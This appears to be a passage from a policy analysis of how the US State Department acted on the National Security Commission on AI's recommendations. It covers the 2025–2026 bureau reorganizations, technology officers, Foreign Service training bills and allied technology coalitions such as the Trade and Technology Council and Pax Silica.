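On 22 April 2025 Secretary Marco Rubio announced a reorganization of the whole Department, which he called "bloated, bureaucratic, and unable to perform its essential diplomatic mission" (Weber, *Rubio downgrades cyber-AI office in major State Dept. reorganization*, 2025). The reorganization would cut about 15 percent of the Department's domestic staff, according to Nextgov's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg* (2025). It moved CDP from the deputy secretary to the Under Secretary for Economic Growth and created a Bureau of Emerging Threats under the arms control under secretary. S/TECH was missing from the new organization chart.

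Fick had left in January, according to Defense One's *Read the State Department's new org chart* (2025), and Jennifer Bachus, a career diplomat, was running CDP as acting head. On 11 July the Department dismissed between nine and eleven of the bureau's staff, including five of the eight people who worked on relations with particular countries and regions. It also removed Bachus. People familiar with the changes told Cybersecurity Dive where the pieces would go:

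| Unit before July 2025 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace security | Moved to the Bureau of Emerging Threats |
| Communications policy | Stayed in CDP, under the economic under secretary |
| Digital freedom | Effectively closed, with many staff moved to the public diplomacy under secretary |
| Strategy, aid programs and communications | Aid programs stayed in CDP; strategy and communications moved to the economic under secretary's staff |
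| S/TECH | All five civil servants dismissed; future of the remaining diplomats unclear |

The Department said that many of the offices it was closing had outlived their purpose, strayed from it or duplicated others. Chris Painter, the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, called the changes "short-sighted and illogical." He expected turf wars, because cyber security and digital policy depend on each other but would now report separately and at a lower level. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that one critic said at a House hearing that the split would create the duplication and waste the administration wanted to avoid. Painter was not a neutral judge, since he had run the office that CDP grew out of, but the Department's own 2018 slides had listed much the same drawbacks.

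The Bureau of Emerging Threats formally opened in March 2026 under Anny Vu, who had recently been chargé d'affaires in China. Its five offices cover cybersecurity, critical infrastructure security, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment, according to ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*. Officials named China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and foreign terrorist groups as its main concerns. Jacobs noted at the time, in *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*, that the Department had not disclosed the bureau's budget or staffing.

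Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, approved of placing the bureau under arms control because this treats cyber, AI and space as part of the same strategic problem as conventional and nuclear weapons, but he doubted that diplomats could work fast enough for conflicts of this kind. Damon Small of Xcape, another security company, said in Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* that a bureau led by career diplomats would favor sanctions and treaties over technical repairs. This criticism seems weaker than he intended, because sanctions and treaties are a foreign ministry's job.

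The new bureau is closer than anything Blinken built to what the Commission endorsed in July 2020. It handles both cyber security and the dangers of emerging technologies, and it reports to the under secretary for arms control. But the resemblance doesn't prove that the Commission influenced it. None of the officials quoted by ABC News mentioned the Commission, and Pompeo had proposed a security bureau under arms control before the Commission endorsed the idea.

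CDP lost its security staff but gained other work. In November 2025, Rubio delegated powers over submarine cables, technology supply chains and the protection of Americans' data to the bureau's ambassador, according to PolicyRisk's *Delegation of Authority; Cyberspace and Digital Policy* (2025). The post was vacant at the time. The bureau also took on science and technology policy, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nominations* (2026), the record of an April 2026 hearing. Adam Cassady, the nominee for ambassador, wrote to the senators that CDP now led on critical and emerging technologies, including quantum and biotechnology. He said the merger had reduced overlap and improved collaboration but gave no examples.

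S/TECH therefore seems to have ended as a separate office, and its subjects were divided between CDP and the disruptive technology office in the new bureau. CDP now combines science policy, digital policy and emerging technology, which is part of what the Commission had wanted for State/Q, but it is a bureau and lacks the cyber security staff. The law may be part of the reason CDP kept its name and its ambassador while S/TECH, which Blinken had set up on his own authority, disappeared. Despite the law, CDP lost its place under the deputy secretary and its staff were split up.

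Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the committee's senior Democrat, noted that the 2022 law makes CDP's ambassador the Department's principal official for cyberspace policy, including efforts to deter cyber adversaries. Cassady promised to follow the law but did not explain how he would do so while the staff for that work belonged to another bureau. The Senate confirmed him on 7 August 2026 by 51 votes to 47, in a package of more than 70 nominees. Matishak wrote in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* that his influence was unclear. If Cassady and Vu disagree over a foreign network that is both a commercial opportunity and a security risk, only a deputy secretary or Rubio can settle it.

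## Technology officers, diplomat training and the allied coalition: proposals and results

A new bureau can settle who speaks for the State Department on AI or 5G, but embassies do much of the daily work. An economic officer at an embassy who also covers a dozen other subjects may be the only American following a telecommunications tender. The Commission therefore wanted more diplomats who understood technology, and a coalition of allies for them to work with. The Department soon acted on the proposal for diplomats, though it emphasized cyber policy more than AI, while nobody built the coalition as the Commission had designed it.

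### Technology officers

NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021) asked the State Department to post dedicated technology officers to embassies and consulates. The officers would argue for American positions, monitor local firms and laboratories, and advise Washington on policy and aid. VentureBeat noted that the final report also called for a larger State Department presence in technology hubs abroad and in the United States. American diplomats don't usually work in American hubs, but the companies there know more about AI than most governments do. Denmark had already sent an ambassador to Silicon Valley in 2017.

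The Department later created the Regional Technology Officer Program. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Foreign Policy* listed it with CDP and S/TECH as a sign that the Department was beginning to build the capacity it needed. As Schmidt's successor to the Commission, the project had reason to welcome the program. Congress wrote the program into law in December 2022, in the same defense act that set out CDP's duties.

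The regional technology officers are one of the closest matches between the Commission's advice and what the Department did. The main difference is scale, since a regional officer covers several countries and the Commission wanted specialists in each important hub.

### Courses at the Foreign Service Institute

The Foreign Service Institute, in Arlington, Virginia, is the Department's training school. The Commission wanted it to add modules on AI to four kinds of existing course:

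- the seminar for new ambassadors
- the course for deputy chiefs of mission, who are the second-ranking officials at embassies
- the tradecraft courses for political and economic officers
- the orientation course for new entrants

The commission also wanted a stand-alone course on emerging technologies and foreign policy, which would train fewer officers than the module but in more depth. The module, as part of a course that everyone takes, would give some grounding even to an ambassador who would never choose a technology class.

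GAO reported in January 2024 that CDP had set up a Cyber and Digital Policy Officer course at the institute and was working on an on-demand version for staff abroad. Fick, the bureau's head, told the auditors that he wanted a trained officer at every embassy by the end of that year. The report was published too early to show whether he succeeded, and it did not include a count of the officers already trained.

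The Department also changed some of its incentives. It made fluency in cyber topics a criterion for selecting ambassadors, started an annual award for technology diplomacy, and began work on a system to identify staff with cyber skills and match them to jobs. The preface to its *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) describes building expertise in cyber, digital and emerging technology as a priority. Such incentives may do more than a course, because ambitious officers have little reason to learn a subject that doesn't help their careers.

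Fick's goal was easier to reach than the Commission's because an officer who has taken a course may still spend most of the week on trade or politics, while a technology officer works mainly on technology. The course covered cyber and digital policy, so offering it doesn't show that many diplomats learned about AI. The Department moved partway toward Prescott's idea of spreading expertise among its staff.

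Staff cuts then removed some of the people who had that expertise. In July 2025 the Department fired nearly 1,350 employees in one day, according to The Foreign Service Journal's *The Missing Badge* (2026). That total does not show how many had technology training, but CDP lost country and regional staff, who were probably the people a technology officer abroad would have called for help.

### Training in the 2026 House bill

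Congress returned to the subject in June 2026 with House bill H.R. 9086, the *Foreign Service Modernization Act* (2026). Section 615 would require every member of the Foreign Service, including ambassadors and political appointees, to complete annual training in cybersecurity, technology use and AI governance.

The section lists ten required subjects, most of which concern the Department's own security. These include phishing, handling classified information, using personal devices, approved software, and reporting suspected break-ins. One subject covers the responsible use of AI systems, and another covers semiconductor supply chains and dependence on foreign technology. Ambassadors and their deputies would get extra training on managing technology risks at their posts, and so would system administrators, staff at dangerous posts and several other groups. The Department would record who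 completed the training and could consider it in evaluations and leadership assignments.

Section 615 would reach more people than the Commission's modules, and more often, but it would mainly teach diplomats to protect their phones and use AI tools safely. An officer could pass the training every year and still be unable to explain American AI policy to a foreign ministry or follow a dispute over a technical standard. A Technology Modernization Fund project has the same emphasis. The fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems, put $18.2 million into secure AI tools for the State Department and listed a training program among the launch requirements.

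Section 611 of the bill is closer to the Commission's approach, though it deals with critical minerals. It would require new economic officers to take a course on global supply chains and competition with China. Officers assigned to countries with important mineral industries would also study local resources, market structures and ways to advance American interests in negotiations. A similar course on AI or telecommunications would closely match what the commissioners had in mind.

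Representatives Mike Lawler and Brian Mast, both Republicans, introduced H.R. 9086 on 2 June. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which Mast chairs, approved it that month by 38 votes to 2. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Foreign Service Modernization Act* (2026) presents the bill as the first comprehensive review of the Foreign Service Act since 1980. Lawler also offered the text as an amendment to a larger measure, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

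The bill's best chance of passing was as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027. The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA 2026), the diplomats' union, told its members in August that it expected the act to include provisions from the bill. It thought Congress was unlikely to take up the final act before the session after the November elections, and warned that the whole effort could still fail.

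A Senate proposal for the same defense act might do more for technology skills than another annual requirement. It would create a "training float," with 8 to 10 percent of the Department's staff in long-term professional development at any time. Without spare staff, an embassy that sends an officer away for months of study must leave the job empty or ask a colleague to do it. But as AFSA pointed out, such provisions only authorize changes, and the Foreign Service has faced several years of cuts.

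### The international strategy and its four initiatives

The Commission proposed an International Science and Technology Strategy for working with allies. The White House would ask the State Department to lead it, and it would form the foreign part of a wider National Technology Strategy. The Commission planned the international strategy around four initiatives: a coalition, a digital aid program, a national plan for the tools of foreign policy, and a research hub.

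The coalition was the center of the plan. The Emerging Technology Coalition would bring like-minded countries together, either within a larger summit of democracies or on its own, to coordinate their policies in seven areas:

- technical standards and norms
- joint research on AI and digital infrastructure
- human rights, including common action against censorship, hostile information operations and illiberal surveillance
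- data-sharing, including the legal barriers to it
- the protection of innovation through export controls, investment screening, supply chains and intellectual property
- AI talent, through exchanges, joint training and common standards for skills
- the International Digital Democracy Initiative, the program of digital aid

President Biden's first Summit for Democracy, in December 2021, was an obvious occasion to launch such a coalition. It produced pledges and aid programs but no standing body to pursue the seven-part agenda.

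The May 2024 strategy for cyberspace and digital policy partly met the Commission's call for an overall strategy. State Department officials had told GAO that they had no single strategy for cyber diplomacy and worked from several documents, and the new strategy filled some of that gap. Its organizing idea was "digital solidarity," meaning that partners help one another build secure technology and stand together when someone attacks it. The Commission had wanted a strategy that also directed research, development finance and export controls.

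Under the proposed International Digital Democracy Initiative, allies would have coordinated their aid so that poorer countries could buy secure and open digital systems instead of Chinese ones. Nobody created a program with that name, but several others did parts of its work. The Summit for Democracy led to a Presidential Initiative for Democratic Renewal, which included technology projects. More than 60 countries joined the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, a statement in favor of an open and secure network. The State Department and USAID, the American aid agency, ran a Digital Connectivity and Cybersecurity Partnership, which promoted investment in networks and better security practices.

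One project in that partnership, the Digital Asia Accelerator, trained 24,500 people in digital skills and gave more than 2.3 million access to information on digital safety, according to its officials. The Commission's proposal was meant to get governments to choose different suppliers, and these figures do not measure whether any did.

The funding was also small relative to the need. NSCAI cited a forecast that the world would need $8.9 trillion of telecommunications investment over about twenty years and would fall roughly $1 trillion short. The CHIPS Act fund totals $500 million, or one two-thousandth of that shortfall. This comparison is a little unfair because the Commission had hoped that public money would draw in private investment, but the private share would have had to be very large. The partnership lost its co-chair in 2025, when the administration dismantled USAID.

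The Commission wanted one government-wide plan for technical standards, foreign aid, development finance and export controls. The U.S. government used all four tools but largely ran them separately. The White House published a standards strategy in May 2023. Under agreements with the State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP), the Commerce Department gave foreign governments legal and technical advice on 5G security. Commerce also restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China from October 2022.

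The Commission's proposed Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI) would have had a physical center in the United States, start-up funding from the U.S. government, and the National Science Foundation as its main American partner. Members would have pooled researchers and equipment and agreed on common rules for research integrity. The Commission also wanted American institutes to support the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that sponsors research on responsible AI. It proposed using the existing O and J visas to bring foreign researchers to joint projects.

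The government did not open the institute. The nearest substitute was a network of national AI safety institutes that the United States convened in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members tested AI models together, but the network linked existing bodies and had no common laboratory. In October 2023, Biden ordered agencies to process AI specialists' visa applications faster, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

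### One coalition or many networks

In a speech at the Commission's July 2021 summit, Blinken chose a looser design than a single coalition. According to Peterson, he said the administration wanted to build networks of technology partnerships with other democracies. Members of a single coalition can trade a concession on data for one on export controls, because the same governments discuss both. Separate networks can each include only the countries that matter for their subject, and a dispute in one need not stop the others.

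An annex to the Commission's interim report and third-quarter recommendations of 2020 set out a "Coalition of Coalitions" strategy, in which the United States would pursue its goals through several groups at once. The Emerging Technology Coalition proposed in 2021 was therefore more centralized, and Blinken's networks were close to the 2020 strategy.

The main groupings rested on different things:

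| Grouping | Started | Main basis | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | 2020 | Shared principles for AI | Merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024 |
| U.S.–EU Trade and Technology Council | 2021 | Democratic values and trade | Held its sixth ministerial meeting in April 2024, and no other under Biden |
| Quad technology working group | 2021 | Democratic values, then increasingly supply chains | Quad ministers launched a critical minerals initiative in July 2025 |
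| Pax Silica | December 2025 | Supply chains | Took in new members in early 2026 |
| American AI exports program | July 2025 | Sales | Commerce Department began setting it up in October 2025 |

The Trade and Technology Council came closest to the coalition the Commission proposed. Its ten working groups dealt with standards, data, export controls, investment screening, supply chains and the misuse of technology, which overlap with at least four of the seven areas. According to GAO, the State Department used it to keep technology standards in line with American values. But it had only two members, and it depended on cabinet officials continuing to meet. When Trump returned to office, his administration negotiated with the European Union mainly over tariffs.

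The leaders of the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) set up the technology working group in March 2021 and that September published principles citing their shared democratic values. Because it included India, the Quad suited the contest with China better than a purely Western group would have. The Global Partnership on AI was broader, with nineteen members when the Commission wrote, including Brazil, Mexico and Singapore, but it sponsored research and could not coordinate export controls or finance a network.

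The State Department launched Pax Silica to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Japan, South Korea and Britain were early signatories, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. Neither Gulf state is a democracy, so a coalition based on democratic values would have had trouble including them, but both have money and energy for data centers.

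The exports program is more a sales program than an alliance. Trump ordered the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models, software and security, with help from federal lenders and diplomats. The program serves one of the Commission's aims, giving countries a competitive alternative to Chinese infrastructure. But unlike the Commission's proposals, it does not link such offers to privacy, openness and human rights.

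### Should democratic values decide the membership?

One argument for a coalition of democracies is the size of their combined market. A company can ignore one country's rules more easily than those of many rich countries at once, so democracies that agree on a standard have a good chance of spreading it. Shared values also make some kinds of cooperation easier, because a government will more readily give a partner access to health data or advanced research if it trusts that country's courts and privacy laws. There is also a military argument, since NSCAI warned that incompatible digital systems could hamper allied forces and put American troops at risk.

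China's reach makes the argument for an allied coalition more urgent. *Digital Silk Road* (2025) covers the competition in undersea cables, mobile networks, satellites, data centers, AI and smart cities. Few allies on their own could offer an alternative in all of these fields.

Skeptics answer that democracies disagree about the very subjects the coalition would cover. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States because of American surveillance law, and a replacement took three years. Trade interests also differ. Dutch and Japanese companies sell chipmaking equipment to China, so export controls can be much harder for their governments to accept than for American politicians.

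Disagreement among allies is the usual argument for having a forum. That argument is fair for technical differences, but a forum cannot overrule a court or a parliament. The German Marshall Fund (GMF), a think tank on transatlantic affairs, recommended that allies coordinate to share supply-chain data, respond to shortages and reconcile differences over export controls and standards. In the best example of allied action on technology in these years, the Netherlands and Japan tightened their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023 after private talks with Washington. A broad coalition played little part, and three governments were enough because their companies made most of the crucial machines.

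The other main objection is that a coalition of democracies excludes useful partners. *Digital Solidarity in U.S. Foreign Policy* (2024) argues that the United States should narrow the technological competition, focus more on values than on which country is acting, and be willing to work with China on standards for emerging technology. On this view, Washington should judge a surveillance system by what it does, regardless of who sells it. Countries that do not want to choose between the United States and China might also find this policy easier to support.

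The Commission could partly defend choosing coalition members by their values. It also proposed digital aid for countries around the world and regular high-level talks with Beijing on science and technology, and coalition members could still have negotiated with outsiders. This defense is weaker for supply chains, because a supply arrangement works only if it includes countries with the right minerals or enough electricity. Values are therefore a poor test for cooperation on minerals and chips, but a better one for joint research and shared data, where trust matters most.

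A coalition based on values also needs an American government that wants to promote them. The United States helped found the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that defends free expression on the internet and had 37 members when GAO reviewed it. In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organizations, including the Freedom Online Coalition.
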